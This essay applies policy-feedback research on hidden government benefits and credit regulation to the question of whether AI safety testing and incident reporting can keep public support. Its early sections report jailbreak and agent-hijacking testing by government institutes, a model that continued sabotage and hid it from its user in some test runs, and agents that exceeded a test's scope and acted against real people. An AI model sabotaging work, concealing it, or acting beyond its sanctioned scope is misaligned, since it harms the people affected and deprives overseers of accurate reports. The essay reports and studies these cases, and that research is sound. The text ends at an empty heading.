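# The submerged state problem for AI safeguards: whether unseen protections can keep public support

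## What AI safeguards are and why some policies win defenders

The political scientist Suzanne Mettler uses the term "submerged state" for public policies that work through the tax code or private organisations, so that the people who benefit do not notice government's part in them. Research on such policies suggests that people seldom credit or defend what they cannot see. AI safeguards may have the same problem. These safeguards are the testing of AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, the reporting of AI incidents, and the government bodies that do this work or receive its results. Much of the work involves only a few company engineers and civil servants, and when it goes well, nothing happens that an outsider could notice.

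In May 2025, a team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, began attacking the protections that OpenAI was building to stop people from using its models to make biological weapons. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the arrangement. OpenAI gave the testers prototypes that the public could not use, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of the automated monitors that check for dangerous requests. The testers looked for "universal jailbreaks", attacks that get past the protections whatever the harmful request is. When they found a weakness, OpenAI worked on it and they tried again. The two sides met about once a week through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, and the institute's work produced more than a dozen detailed reports. Some of the flaws let malicious material pass in or out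 without triggering any moderation, and OpenAI changed the product's configuration to close them.

OpenAI did not date each fix, so some may have come after a launch. But the work began two months before ChatGPT Agent was released, and users would have seen no sign of the flaws OpenAI fixed before then. OpenAI published its account in September, on a page that most of its customers had no reason to visit.

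Flaws found after release can get just as little public attention. That July the American counterpart of the UK institute found two security holes in ChatGPT Agent, this time in the version already on sale. An attacker who combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent could take over the computers the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the holes within one business day. In 2026 the UK institute found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI updated its protections, but according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, a configuration problem kept the institute from checking whether the final version worked.

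### Testing, reporting and the institutes

Model testing means giving an AI model tasks, or attacking it, under controlled conditions to learn what it can do and how it behaves. Testers check, for example, whether it could help someone break into a network or grow a pathogen, whether it would deceive the people it works for, and how hard it is to get round its refusals. Developers do much of this testing themselves and publish the results in "system cards", long documents that accompany a release, but outsiders do some of it. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 included results from the UK institute and two independent research groups, METR and Apollo Research. The UK institute had checked whether the model would deliberately do bad work when asked to help with AI safety research. It found no confirmed case when the model started fresh. When testers placed the model in a task where sabotage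 was already under way, it continued the sabotage in about 1% of runs, and in roughly three-quarters of those it left the sabotage out of its messages to the user. Test results can change how a model is released. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) records that the company strengthened its protections because the model had reached the "Critical" level for hacking, the first OpenAI model to do so.

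Incident reporting means telling someone who can act that an AI system has caused harm, come close to it, or gone beyond its limits. The report may go from a developer to a government, from a tester to a developer, or to the public. An incident in 2026 involved two of these routes. On 28 July, security staff at AISI, a safety institute, noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine hacking test. AISI disclosed in its *Incident Report* that AI agents under test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations. The institute had given them open internet access and switched off some safety filters, as it does when it wants to know what a model can do. On 3 August, it told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another lab had gone beyond the scope of the test. OpenAI's response included plans for clearer rules on notifying others of an incident.

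A safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models. The main examples are the UK institute and the centre in the US Commerce Department, which was called CAISI until autumn 2026 and is now called CAISSI. OpenAI describes its agreements with both as voluntary. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK institute says its testers found vulnerabilities in every system they examined. For certain kinds of malicious request, they also found a fortyfold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. Progress in this field often means that an attack takes longer, which gives the public little to feel grateful for.

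### Policy feedback

Whether anyone defends such work depends on more than its quality. An existing policy can shape later politics, for example by creating groups that defend or attack it. Political scientists call this effect policy feedback. The idea goes back at least to E. E. Schattschneider, who wrote in 1935 that "new policies create a new politics". Pierson (1993), in *When Effect Becomes Cause*, sorted the many later versions of the claim into two channels.

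A policy can affect its own political support in two ways. It can give people something worth protecting, along with money, organisation or access to officials that they can use politically. People also pick up cues from their dealings with a policy about what government does, where their own interests lie and who is on their side. The pensions that the United States paid to Civil War veterans had both kinds of effect, in opposite directions. After Congress made the early pensions more generous, veterans organised to demand more. Middle-class reformers saw the same pensions as a scandal of political patronage and became wary of federal social spending in general.

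Social Security, the American public pension, is the standard example of feedback that protects a policy. It pays retired people a regular income that they know comes from the government. They have a large stake in it and can work out what they would lose if a politician proposed a cut. They are also represented by the American Association of Retired Persons, now AARP, which grew in part because public health benefits for the elderly were inadequate. People joined to buy the health insurance it sold before Medicare existed and the policies it has sold since to fill Medicare's gaps. Pierson judged that the resulting lobby had no equal in other countries.

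Gratitude is only part of why Social Security has lasted, though. Current workers pay the pensions of current retirees, so replacing the system with private savings would make one generation pay twice, for its parents' retirement and its own. Pierson gives this as one reason Ronald Reagan could not restructure public pensions. Margaret Thatcher shifted a good deal of Britain's retirement provision into private hands. She faced a much smaller double payment because alternating governments had never let a comparable scheme mature. Pierson calls the American situation "lock-in", meaning that people and firms have made commitments around a policy that are expensive to reverse. Lock-in can keep a policy in place even if nobody likes or notices it. An AI safeguard might last in the same way if companies built their release procedures around it.

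Feedback can also produce opponents. The American regulatory laws of the early 1970s applied to many industries at once. Pierson, drawing on the political scientist David Vogel, writes that this led executives in different industries to discover common interests and build or revive lobbies to pursue them. AI safeguards look more like those laws than like a pension, because they put demands on a few companies and pay no one a benefit.

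Pierson wrote in 1993 that persuasive examples of feedback were easy to find, but that hardly anyone had established how often it occurs or under what conditions. Social Security therefore shows how strong feedback can be, but it is a poor guide to how much feedback a typical policy produces.

### Visibility, traceability and proximity

In *Policy Makes Politics*, a review of the research, Campbell names several features of a policy's design that help explain why some policies set off this process and others do not: its size, visibility, traceability and proximity, and how officials administer it. Visibility, traceability and proximity matter most for AI safeguards.

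Visibility is whether people can perceive that a policy, or its effect on them, exists. Pierson takes his version from Douglas Arnold's *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990), a study of how members of Congress anticipate voters' reactions. In this version, voters must experience an outcome that they can notice and that leads them to ask what caused it. Visibility can vary independently of how much a policy does. Voters notice income tax more than they notice duties included in prices, and Pierson reports one account in which governments that rely on the less noticeable taxes can keep overall taxation higher. A benefit is easier to see when it arrives in one package for a concentrated group than when it is spread thinly and paid occasionally.

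Traceability is whether people can connect an effect they perceive to a government action. In Arnold's account, this requires a perceptible effect, an identifiable government action and a plausible link between them. If any of these is missing, government gets neither credit nor blame. People also respond less strongly when more steps separate the action from the effect. A manufacturer sees at once what a tariff does for its profits, but a shopper who dislikes the price of a shirt is unlikely to think of trade policy. Pierson also asks whether voters can link the action to a particular politician. After American savings and loan institutions collapsed, the legislative history was so tangled that even a furious taxpayer could not work out whom to hold responsible.

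In the case of the UK institute and OpenAI, the chain fails at its first step. The government acted, and OpenAI has described how this led to stronger protections, but there was no effect that a user could perceive.

Proximity is how directly a policy touches a person's own life. The term in this sense comes from Soss and Schram (2007), in *A Public Transformed?*, who examined a hope that some American progressives held in the 1990s. If Democrats reformed welfare, the thinking went, poverty politics would lose its racial charge and the public would become readier to spend money on the poor. Soss and Schram found that the reform changed mass opinion very little. Their explanation was that welfare was visible but distant: most Americans had heard a great deal about it and had no dealings with it, so the reform gave them no new experience from which to revise their views. That result is awkward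 for anyone who thinks publicity alone will win friends for AI testing. Few people will ever have a direct encounter with a safeguard against biological weapons, however often they hear about it. (Arnold used "proximity" for something else, the closeness of affected people to one another. Homeowners around the same toxic dump can compare notes, while disability claimants scattered across a country mostly cannot.)

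Invisibility is easy to confuse with secrecy and low salience. A policy can be invisible even when its text is public. In *Invisibility and Policy Design*, Mettler gives the example of the tax deduction for mortgage interest, which homeowners tend to see as a tax cut and not as government help. Secrecy means that someone withholds information on purpose. When OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, it published a summary of its internal report on the product's biological and chemical safeguards but kept back details that attackers might use. Low salience means that people know something exists but pay it no attention. For example, passengers who have seen the inspection certificate in a lift hundreds of times could not say who signed it.

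The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Better labelling may help an invisible policy. Publishing a secret has drawbacks, which may outweigh the benefits. If people already know about a policy and ignore it, telling them again will probably achieve little. The testing of OpenAI's safeguards in 2025 had elements of all three. Users could not perceive it, OpenAI did not publish the jailbreaks, and the September account was publicly available.

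### The argument in four premises

The case for worrying about the politics of AI safeguards, and for doing something about it, rests on four premises:

1. Hidden policies earn little loyalty.
2. Policies without loyal defenders are easier to undo.
3. AI safeguards are hidden in the relevant way.
4. Visibility can be designed in at a tolerable cost.

If hidden policies earn little loyalty, policies without defenders are easier to undo, and AI safeguards are hidden, then a government could close a safety institute or drop a reporting rule and expect few voters to object. The claim about visibility and its drawbacks is a separate step that leads from this worry to a recommendation. Someone could reject that claim and still think the safeguards are politically exposed, but they would then have to look for protection somewhere other than public opinion.

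Each premise is open to doubt. The evidence that hidden policies lack loyal supporters comes largely from research on benefits, where a person receives money or a service without seeing where it came from. A safeguard usually helps by preventing harm to people who can't be identified. That help may well be even harder to appreciate, but this is an inference from research on a different kind of policy.

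The claim that undefended policies are easier to undo seems more doubtful, at least if "defenders" means the general public. Tax breaks are a counterexample, since they are about as hidden as policies get and many have lasted for decades. Pierson attributes this to their being "quiet". They escape the annual scrutiny that ordinary spending receives, and they produce no events that would put their reform on the agenda. Their potential opponents overlook them too. They also have organised defenders, meaning firms, professions, unions or campaign groups with the means and motive to protect a policy. Mettler points out in *Why Americans Can't See Government* that the well-off people who gain most from tax breaks know what they are getting and lobby to keep it. A hidden policy may therefore be safe if it has a few attentive defenders. We would need evidence to know whether AI safeguards have them,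 but the companies that work with the institutes are among the candidates.

Whether the safeguards count as hidden depends on which audience matters. OpenAI's engineers must have known about the government team, since they were meeting it nearly every week, but voters may not have. The audience that matters more is the one that could save an institute if a minister wanted to close it.

Pierson's account of NASA, the American space agency, shows a risk of designing policies to be visible. NASA chose a crewed shuttle over uncrewed alternatives, which drew far more public attention to individual flights. Its supporters hoped the attention would strengthen support for the space programme, but when the shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, it made the damage to NASA's reputation worse. A safety institute that advertises its successes would run a similar risk the first time it missed something serious.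 It would also face a difficulty that NASA's publicists did not have, because a detailed account of a flaw can help people exploit it.

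## The submerged state: Mettler's argument and evidence

Mettler based her case for the first premise, that hidden policies earn little loyalty, largely on benefits that Americans receive through the tax system. Budget specialists call these benefits "tax expenditures". The government collects less tax from people who do something it wants to encourage, such as buying a home, saving for retirement or paying for college.

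### How a tax break delivers a benefit

The mortgage interest deduction lets homeowners subtract the interest on a home loan from their taxable income. Suppose a couple have a taxable income of $400,000, pay 35% tax on the top slice of it, and pay $10,000 a year in mortgage interest. The deduction lowers their taxable income to $390,000, which saves them $3,500 (35% of $10,000). If the government had instead taxed the full $400,000 and sent them a cheque for $3,500, both the couple and the Treasury would have been left with just as much money.

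A couple who pay a lower tax rate save less by deducting the same amount of interest. The incomes in this comparison are illustrative, and the deduction and tax rates come from an example in Faricy and Ellis (2013), *Public Attitudes Toward Social Spending in the United States*.

| | Higher-income couple | Lower-income couple |
|---|---|---|
| Taxable income before the deduction | $400,000 | $60,000 |
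| Mortgage interest | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Tax rate on the top $10,000 of income | 35% | 15% |
| Tax saved | $3,500 | $1,500 |
| Cheque of equal value | $3,500 | $1,500 |

In practice the gap is wider, because richer households tend to have bigger mortgages and are more likely to itemise their deductions, which they must do to claim the mortgage interest deduction. Mettler reported in a 2011 article for the Washington Monthly that households with incomes of $100,000 or more, the top 15%, received 69% of the deduction's benefits in 2004. She put the deduction's expected cost in 2011 at $104.5 billion, and the cost of leaving employers' health insurance untaxed at $177 billion.

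Many libertarians and conservatives object to the term "tax expenditure", arguing that a person who pays less tax is keeping their own money. Mettler answers that someone has to pay for the tax break, through higher taxes elsewhere or a larger deficit. She is right about the budget, but the objection affects how to interpret her survey. A homeowner who sees the deduction as keeping her own money may know exactly what she gets from it and disagree with Mettler only about what to call it.

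### The 2008 survey

In 2008 Cornell University's Survey Research Institute questioned a random national sample of 1,000 Americans for Mettler, plus 200 more people aged 18 to 34 and 200 more from households with incomes below $35,000. The fullest account is Mettler and Koch (2012), *Who Says They Have Ever Used A Government Social Program?* The institute first told respondents that some Americans report having used a government social program and others report never having used one, then asked, "have you ever used a government social program, or not?"

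Of those who replied, 57% said they had never used a government programme. Interviewers later asked respondents about 21 federal programmes one at a time, describing a programme when someone hesitated. About 95% of the people who had said no had used at least one of the programmes, and 58% had used four or more.

The finding became known through a table in Mettler (2010), in *Reconstituting the Submerged State*, which Good Authority's *The invisible American welfare state* (2011) reprinted under the description "jawdropping". That version covered 19 programmes. Mettler and Koch added employers' health insurance and retirement plans:

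| Programme | Delivery | Users who said they had never used a "government social program" |
|---|---|---|
| College savings accounts (529 or Coverdell) | Hidden | 64% |
| Employer health insurance | Hidden | 64% |
| Employer retirement benefits | Hidden | 62% |
| Mortgage interest deduction | Hidden | 60% |
| Tax credits for tuition (Hope or Lifetime Learning) | Hidden | 60% |
| Student loans | Hidden | 53% |
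| Tax credit for child and dependent care | Hidden | 52% |
| Earned Income Tax Credit, for low-paid workers | Hidden | 47% |
| Social Security pensions and survivors' benefits | Direct | 44% |
| Pell Grants, for poorer students | Direct | 43% |
| Unemployment insurance | Direct | 43% |
| Veterans' benefits other than the G.I. Bill | Direct | 42% |
| G.I. Bill, for veterans' education | Direct | 40% |
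| Medicare | Direct | 40% |
| Head Start, for poor children under school age | Direct | 37% |
| Social Security disability benefits | Direct | 29% |
| Supplemental Security Income | Direct | 28% |
| Medicaid | Direct | 28% |
| Subsidised housing | Direct | 27% |
| Welfare | Direct | 27% |
| Food stamps | Direct | 25% |

Every hidden programme scores higher than every direct one, though only three points separate the Earned Income Tax Credit from Social Security. The direct programmes also differ considerably, which Mettler and Koch attribute to how much people have to deal with officials. People on food stamps must prove their eligibility repeatedly. Students usually get Pell Grants through their college. The Roosevelt administration deliberately made Social Security look like private insurance by taking contributions from wages and basing pensions on past earnings.

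The 60% figure is the share of people claiming the mortgage deduction who said they had never used a government social program. The survey didn't ask them whether the deduction itself was a government benefit, and some of the other 40% may have been thinking of unemployment pay. The table also doesn't rank programs by the loyalty of their users. Social Security has the strongest defenders of any American benefit, yet 44% of the people who had received it said they had never used a government social program. Food stamp users were the most likely to say they had used one, but they have no lobby like AARP.

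A less famous part of the survey comes closer to measuring loyalty. Voters said whether they had ever considered a candidate's position on a particular programme. Mettler reports in the Washington Monthly that 21% of food stamp users had done so for food stamps, compared with 14% of homeowners for the mortgage deduction. Among campaign donors, 17.7% of food stamp users and 8.1% of the homeowners had given partly with the programme in mind. Users of Social Security and Medicare were far more active than users of tax breaks. These results support the first premise, but visibility may not fully explain the difference. Losing food stamps may leave a family struggling to eat, and few people who lose a tax deduction face anything so serious.

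Mettler and Koch tried to separate the effect of a programme's design from differences between the people who use it. They estimated how many direct and how many hidden programmes each person was likely to have used, given their income, education, age, sex, race and ethnicity. People with a high estimate for direct programmes more often answered yes to the opening question, and those with a high estimate for hidden programmes more often answered no.

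However, these two results are nearly the same finding. Income is the only variable in the estimates that the second step leaves out, and richer people tend to use more hidden programmes and fewer direct ones. Both results therefore reflect that better-off people said no more often. Treating this as an effect of programme design requires assuming that income affects the answer only through the programmes people use. Mettler and Koch defend this assumption by reporting that income had no significant effect of its own in a simpler model, or in versions that relied on disability or unemployment instead.

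### Ignorance, or dislike of a phrase

Critics of the survey argue that the wording of the question explains the answers more simply. American conservatives have campaigned against "social programs" since the 1980s, and many people associate the phrase with welfare for the poor. Someone could know that the government subsidises her mortgage and still say she has never used a social program.

Mettler and Koch had the same suspicion, and their data partly support it. Among people with the same history of programme use, they estimated that an extreme conservative had a 31% chance of saying yes and an extreme liberal had a 54% chance. People with very unfavourable views of welfare had about a 35% chance, against 48% for those with very favourable views. But the chance also rose with political knowledge, from about 30% for people who could answer one of four factual questions about American politics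 to more than 50% for people who could answer all four. Mettler and Koch acknowledge that their analysis rests on one question at the start of one survey, and they call for experiments with other wording.

SoRelle and Shanks (2024), in *The policy acknowledgement gap*, ran experiments to find out why people fail to report their use of government programmes. They compared three explanations: delivery, which is Mettler's own; definition, or what people take a "government social program" to be; and desirability, or people's reluctance to admit to using one. They found that more than one of these contributed. They also found a gap between the parties that persisted despite treatments designed to minimise it, which is hard to explain by ignorance alone.

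Mettler has a reasonable reply. The 2008 survey also asked people whether they agreed that "Government has given me opportunities to improve my standard of living", which avoids the loaded phrase "social program". Among people of the same income, education, age, race and sex, those who had used more direct programmes were more likely to agree, and those who had used more tax breaks were less likely to. So the difference between hidden and direct programmes does not depend entirely on that phrase.

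The second result is odd, though, because if people simply fail to notice that tax breaks come from government, using more of them shouldn't change their answer. Mettler thinks the design of tax breaks leads people to credit their own efforts for what they have gained. People who claim many tax breaks may also have been more self-reliant in outlook to begin with. When Thomhave interviewed her about her 2018 book, Mettler said hidden policies typically have no influence on attitudes to government, which fits the idea of invisibility better.

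The comparison between the Earned Income Tax Credit and food stamps also supports Mettler's argument. Both go to people with low incomes, but 47% of those who had claimed the tax credit denied having used a government social program, compared with 25% of those who had used food stamps. Dislike of the phrase "government social program" ought to affect both groups, though perhaps unequally, since the credit goes to people with jobs, who may feel they have earned it. Still, delivery probably explains part of the gap in her table and ideology another part. We can't tell from the survey how large each part is.

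### A tax cut that few voters noticed

The 2009 tax cut is more convincing evidence than the survey that people can miss a benefit altogether, because nobody had to decide whether it counted as a social programme. Barack Obama's economic stimulus included a tax credit that most workers received through their pay, with employers withholding a little less tax. In *Row! Row!*, a review of Mettler's 2011 book *The Submerged State*, Schmitt reports that only 12% of voters in one poll knew that their taxes had gone down.

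George W. Bush, by contrast, had publicised his 2001 tax cut. The government wrote to taxpayers that Congress had passed the cut, that Bush had signed it and that they would receive a cheque, typically for $600. Schmitt thinks this publicity partly explains why the Bush tax cuts were generally popular for the first few years.

The tax cuts of 2001 and 2009 differed in more than how people received the money. Obama's opponents had little wish to believe he had cut their taxes, and the recession made a slightly larger paycheck harder to notice. But 12% is so low that most of Obama's own supporters must have missed the cut too.

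The Obama administration had a good economic reason to deliver the money through people's pay. Schmitt explains that people were more likely to spend it if it arrived that way, and the stimulus was meant to increase spending. A cheque would probably have won Obama more credit but done less for the economy. Making other policies more visible may also make them less effective.

### Whether people mind hidden benefits

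The 2009 tax cut failed the test of visibility, since most people did not notice any change. Homeowners can see that the mortgage deduction lowers their taxes because they have to claim it on a tax return. But many apparently don't connect the saving to a government programme, which is a failure of traceability. People might be very loyal to a benefit like this even if they don't credit the government for it.

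In *The Other Side of the Coin* (2021), Christopher Ellis and Christopher Faricy used national surveys and experiments to study public opinion on tax breaks for social purposes. They found that the tax breaks were widely popular, and that citizens were well aware of them and supported them in line with their own economic interests. People also tended to see those who benefit from tax breaks as more deserving than those who receive direct help. Tax breaks appealed particularly to people who distrust government.

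In a 2013 experiment, Faricy and Ellis asked 373 students at an American university about three benefits: help with mortgage interest, help with retirement saving and food stamps. They randomly varied whether each benefit was described as a tax break or a government payment, and kept its purpose and cost the same. Support for the retirement benefit was 54% when it was described as a tax credit and 40% when it was described as a government payment. The wording made no significant difference to support for the mortgage benefit and almost no difference for food stamps.

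One significant result out of three, from students mostly too young to have a mortgage or a pension, would be weak evidence by itself. But Clarke and Fox (2015), in *Perceptions of Taxing and Spending*, found a strong preference for tax breaks over direct spending across a wide variety of policies, even when the two were economically identical. People also thought the tax breaks cost less. Making government's role less visible can therefore raise support for a benefit, the opposite of what a simple reading of the first premise would predict.

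Some hidden policies seem to get more support when people don't know who gains from them. Faricy and Ellis also told some of the students which people would gain most from each benefit. With this information, support for the retirement benefit fell from 56% to 42%, and support for the mortgage benefit fell from 33% to 21%. In an experiment by Mettler and Matt Guardino, opposition to the mortgage deduction also grew when people learned who gained from it.

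Mettler can accept most of this. Her complaint is that citizens do not see what government does for them, and a tax break can be popular even if that is true. The students' preference for a tax credit over a payment of the same value suggests that they did not see the two as equivalent, as she has argued. Her real disagreement with Ellis and Faricy is over how many people are unaware of the benefits themselves. The 2008 survey is weak evidence for her side of this, because nearly everyone who said no to the opening question later reported using particular programmes when an interviewer named them.

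The first premise is therefore too broad. People give government little credit for hidden benefits, but they may still like the benefits themselves. AI safeguards don't pay anyone a benefit, so they can't gain public support that way.

Visible benefits do not reliably win people over either. Mettler and Koch found that people who acknowledged using a government social program were more supportive of government health insurance and more opposed to privatising Social Security. Much of this association weakened when they controlled for ideology and party, and acknowledging program use was no longer significantly linked to support for guaranteed health insurance if it meant higher taxes. By the time of her 2018 book, Mettler told Thomhave she had been surprised by how little even visible policies affected views of government. People's opinion of welfare predicted those views much more consistently.

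Research on other groups gives similar reasons for caution. Federal farm aid is hard for its recipients to miss, but *Does Receiving Government Assistance Shape Political Attitudes?* found that receiving it was not associated with more positive views of government. It was sometimes related to farmers' views of the particular programme that paid them. Faricy and Ellis (2026), in *Partisanship, Deservingness, and the Attitudinal Policy Feedback Process for Social Policy*, found that Democrats reported positive feelings about using social policies, while Republicans reported more negative ones. If party loyalty affects how people feel even about benefits they have used themselves, it may well affect how they respond to a press release from a safety institute.

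Mettler's position has moved in this direction. In *Making What Government Does Apparent to Citizens* (2019), she notes that policies do not always create constituencies that support them, and that antipathy to government has persisted although Americans use more social policies than ever. She told Thomhave that organisations need to explain to people what government does for them, as AARP does for pensioners and as trade unions once did for about a quarter of Americans. On this view, even a visible policy needs somebody to keep drawing attention to it. She still wants government to make its role more obvious, for example by sending taxpayers a receipt that lists the benefits they have received.

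### The industries behind hidden policies

People who cite Mettler's survey often leave out the other half of her argument. In her 2010 article, she argues that hidden policies have made particular industries more profitable, and that those industries have built up political strength and used it to preserve the policies. Most citizens know little about the policies and don't know what is at stake when someone tries to change them.

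Politicians had reasons to choose hidden designs. Farrell (2011) discusses this part of Mettler's book in *Neo-Liberalism, the Submerged State and the Politics of Nudge*. Conservatives could keep attacking bureaucracy while delivering benefits to their supporters, and could buy off business groups that might otherwise have opposed a policy. Democrats came to favour the same methods. Bill Clinton signed into law tuition tax credits, which Republicans had been proposing since the early 1960s.

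The mortgage deduction shows how this can help a policy survive. Congress included it in the original income tax of 1913, apparently without much thought for its future. It makes borrowing to buy a house cheaper, which benefits people who sell houses and mortgages. Mettler reports in the Washington Monthly that the property industry's campaign contributions rose from $43 million in 1992 to $138 million in 2008, after adjusting for inflation. Its spending on lobbying grew by 73% between 1998 and 2009. The industry has many other interests in Washington, so we can't tell from these figures how much it spent on the deduction alone.

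In his first budget, Obama proposed that people in the top tax brackets save no more than 28 cents in tax for each dollar they deducted, instead of as much as 39 cents. The limit would have covered charitable gifts as well as mortgage interest, and the administration expected it to raise $267 billion over ten years. Similar restrictions had been in force during the 1990s, when house prices and charitable giving both rose strongly.

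Property groups lobbied Congress, wrote to elected officials and bought newspaper advertisements. The president of the National Association of Realtors warned that weakening the deduction would hurt "all families", although the proposal applied only to those with high incomes. Charities and foundations also opposed the plan. Mettler thinks they were in some ways more effective than the property groups, because they could claim to speak for good causes. Democratic leaders in Congress soon distanced themselves from the plan, and Congress did not pass it.

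By then the mortgage interest deduction had lasted for 96 years, even though 60% of the people who had claimed it said they had never used a government social program. Invisibility alone had clearly not made it fragile. Mortgage lenders and estate agents stood to lose business without it, and they had the money and organisation to defend it. An AI company gets useful advice from having its models tested, but not a subsidy that brings in customers.

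Organised defenders can still lose, as they did over student loans. For decades the federal government paid banks to lend to students, a policy that was hidden by Mettler's definition and profitable for the lenders. The lenders fought to keep it, but the Obama administration removed them from the business. The banks had been defending their own role, which students did not need because they could still borrow directly from the government.

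## Why the benefits of regulation are hard to credit to government

A homeowner who claims the mortgage deduction at least sees a smaller tax bill. People protected by rules for companies see nothing like that. If a law caps the late fee on a credit card, the cardholder receives no payment, and the lower fee appears on the bank's statement. Few cardholders know what the fee would have been without the law, and those who notice that it is low will probably think well of the bank.

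AI safeguards have the same problem. The UK institute's testers helped OpenAI fix flaws in its protections, which made ChatGPT safer, but OpenAI gets the credit because people get ChatGPT from the company. OpenAI also gets the blame. When ChatGPT refuses a biology student's harmless question about viruses, the student will be annoyed with OpenAI, even if a government tester's report led to the stricter filter.

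### SoRelle's theory of regulatory feedback

Mallory SoRelle, a political scientist at Duke University, has studied how this affects people's politics in the case of consumer credit (credit cards, mortgages, overdrafts and payday loans). She made the argument in her book *Democracy Declined* (2020). *Privatizing Financial Protection* (SoRelle 2022) set out a broader theory of regulatory feedback, meaning policy feedback produced by rules on private firms.

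Mallory SoRelle starts by asking why borrowers rarely press politicians for changes such as overdraft fee reform, which has broad support. An American bank would typically charge about $34 each time a purchase took an account below zero, so several small purchases could bring several fees. When banks introduced these programmes, they enrolled most customers without telling them. SoRelle showed people a proposal to make cash machines warn customers before an overdraft, limit fees to one per monthly statement, and tie the fee to what the overdraft costs the bank. In an interview, Democracy Paradox's *Mallory SoRelle on the Politics of Consumer Credit* (2021), she said that about 70% of people supported such a reform, with backing from both parties.

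Her explanation runs as follows:

1. Congress wants people to keep borrowing, because the economy depends on their spending. It therefore prefers rules that won't reduce lending, and usually requires lenders to disclose the terms of a loan.
2. The borrower meets the rule as a document from her lender, with nothing on it to show that the government required it.
3. She learns from this that borrowing is a private matter between her and the lender, and that choosing well is her own responsibility.
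4. When a loan goes wrong, she blames the lender or herself.
5. If she complains, she complains to the lender.
6. Members of Congress hear little from borrowers, so they have no strong reason to pass stricter rules.

SoRelle traces the first step to the 1930s. The Roosevelt administration wanted people to spend more but faced political limits on government spending. It offered to cover part of banks' losses on small home-improvement loans, and the banks found that most people repaid. Later governments also used private credit instead of higher wages or a larger welfare state. SoRelle argues that in countries with more generous welfare states, people depend less on credit and governments can restrict it more easily.

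Finance was a highly political subject in the United States in the late 1800s, so Americans have not always thought of debt as a private matter. They still treat comparable questions as political. When Republicans tried to repeal parts of Barack Obama's health insurance law in 2017, callers flooded congressional phone lines. SoRelle concludes that borrowers have learned from the design of credit regulation to leave government out when they think about debt.

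*Disclosure's great, but what consumers really need is protection*, a review in American Banker, complained that she dismisses the influence of banks and their lobbyists too easily. If lobbying is the main reason for weak rules, borrowers' silence matters less than she thinks, though it presumably makes the lobbyists' work easier.

### The laws, the survey and the experiments

SoRelle's first piece of evidence is a dataset of 21 federal credit laws passed between 1968 and 2010, listed in the appendix to *Privatizing Financial Protection*. Eighteen (86%) require disclosure, and twelve (57%) restrict what lenders may do. Ten do both, and eight rely on disclosure alone.

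In the interview, SoRelle described American credit protection as almost entirely a matter of disclosure, but her own table shows more laws with restrictions than that suggests. The table records only whether a law contains a restriction, not how strict it is, so she may still be right about the laws' overall effect. But borrowers have lived under both disclosure rules and restrictions, which makes it harder to say which kind led them to overlook government's role.

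The second piece of evidence is a 2017 survey that asked roughly 1,500 borrowers how much they blamed market actors and how much they blamed government for problems with credit. SoRelle calls the difference between the two the "blame gap". It was 0.14 points wider among people with a bank account than among people without one. The same comparison gave 0.14 points for credit cards and 0.15 points for other loans. All three comparisons allow for race, sex, education, income, age and party.

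The differences are statistically significant but small. White respondents had a gap about 0.2 points wider than everyone else, and all the variables together explained only 6% or 7% of the variation. Credit card holders have also seen much more than disclosure forms, including the bank's advertising and fees, and the survey can't separate these influences.

SoRelle also estimated how blame was related to what people said they would do about a problem. The figures are in points on the survey's scales.

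| Action | Change for each extra point of blame on the market | Change for each extra point of blame on government |
|---|---|---|
| Future action in the market | +0.21 | +0.09 |
| Future political action | −0.02 (not significant) | +0.28 |
| Contacting Congress | +0.04 (not significant) | +0.26 |
| Contacting a federal agency | −0.03 (not significant) | +0.30 |

The pattern supports part of her theory. People who held government responsible were more willing to act politically, but those who blamed the market more were no less willing than those who blamed it less. A borrower who is furious with her bank can apparently still write to Congress if she thinks Congress has a role. AI campaigners would therefore need to persuade people that government has a role too, without having to persuade them to stop holding the companies responsible.

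Willingness to act might itself lead people to see government as responsible, and a survey taken at one moment can't rule that out. SoRelle therefore ran two survey experiments, in 2020 and 2021. She concluded from the survey and experiments together that people's experiences with credit regulation diminish their political engagement, even for reforms they support. In the experiments, 84% of one sample and 76% of the other had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 31% in a large national election survey from 2012. Better-educated people had a somewhat wider blame gap in SoRelle's 2017 survey, so the experiments' participants may have been the kind of people who fit her theory best.

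A simpler explanation for some of the silence is that people like their banks. The Cato Institute's *Americans Distrust Government Financial Regulators as Much as They Distrust Wall Street* reports a survey in which 90% of Americans were satisfied with their own bank and 87% with their credit card company. Cato is a libertarian think tank critical of financial regulation, but the figures are plausible. Someone who is content with her bank may support a limit on overdraft fees and still have no reason to write to a senator about it. The distrust in Cato's title also complicates SoRelle's argument, because people who know that regulators exist may deliberately avoid them.

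### Why disclosure makes the problem worse

The Truth in Lending Act of 1968, which Congress justified as promoting the "informed use of credit", was the model for later disclosure rules. Under a law like this, a lender can offer a bad loan as long as it describes the loan accurately. A borrower who signs has been warned, and is likely to see the consequences as her own fault. The lender also has an incentive to make the description hard to follow. Elizabeth Warren, who proposed the CFPB when she was a law professor, complained that disclosure had become a way to obscure things.

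Even direct help from a government agency can look like the lender's paperwork. In *What Dismantling the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Will Cost Americans*, from Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, SoRelle describes a guide the CFPB wrote that explains the mortgage application line by line. Recent American borrowers received it with their mortgage documents. SoRelle, who studies credit, says she would have been lost without the guide, but it reached her in the same bundle as everything else from the lender.

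She contrasts this with a supermarket, where government inspectors' labels on meat name the department responsible. The comparison suggests two separate faults in credit disclosure, which leaves out the government's name and leaves the decision to the customer. An agency could correct the first by printing its name on the form, but customers would still have to make the decision themselves.

Replacing disclosure with restrictions wouldn't necessarily make government more visible. If Congress bans a bank fee, customers stop seeing it, and within a few years most will have forgotten it existed. A ban may protect people much better than a disclosure form and still earn government less credit. For AI, the closest equivalent to a loan disclosure is a system card, which carries the company's name even when government testers supplied some of the results.

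### Deposit insurance and the sign at the bank

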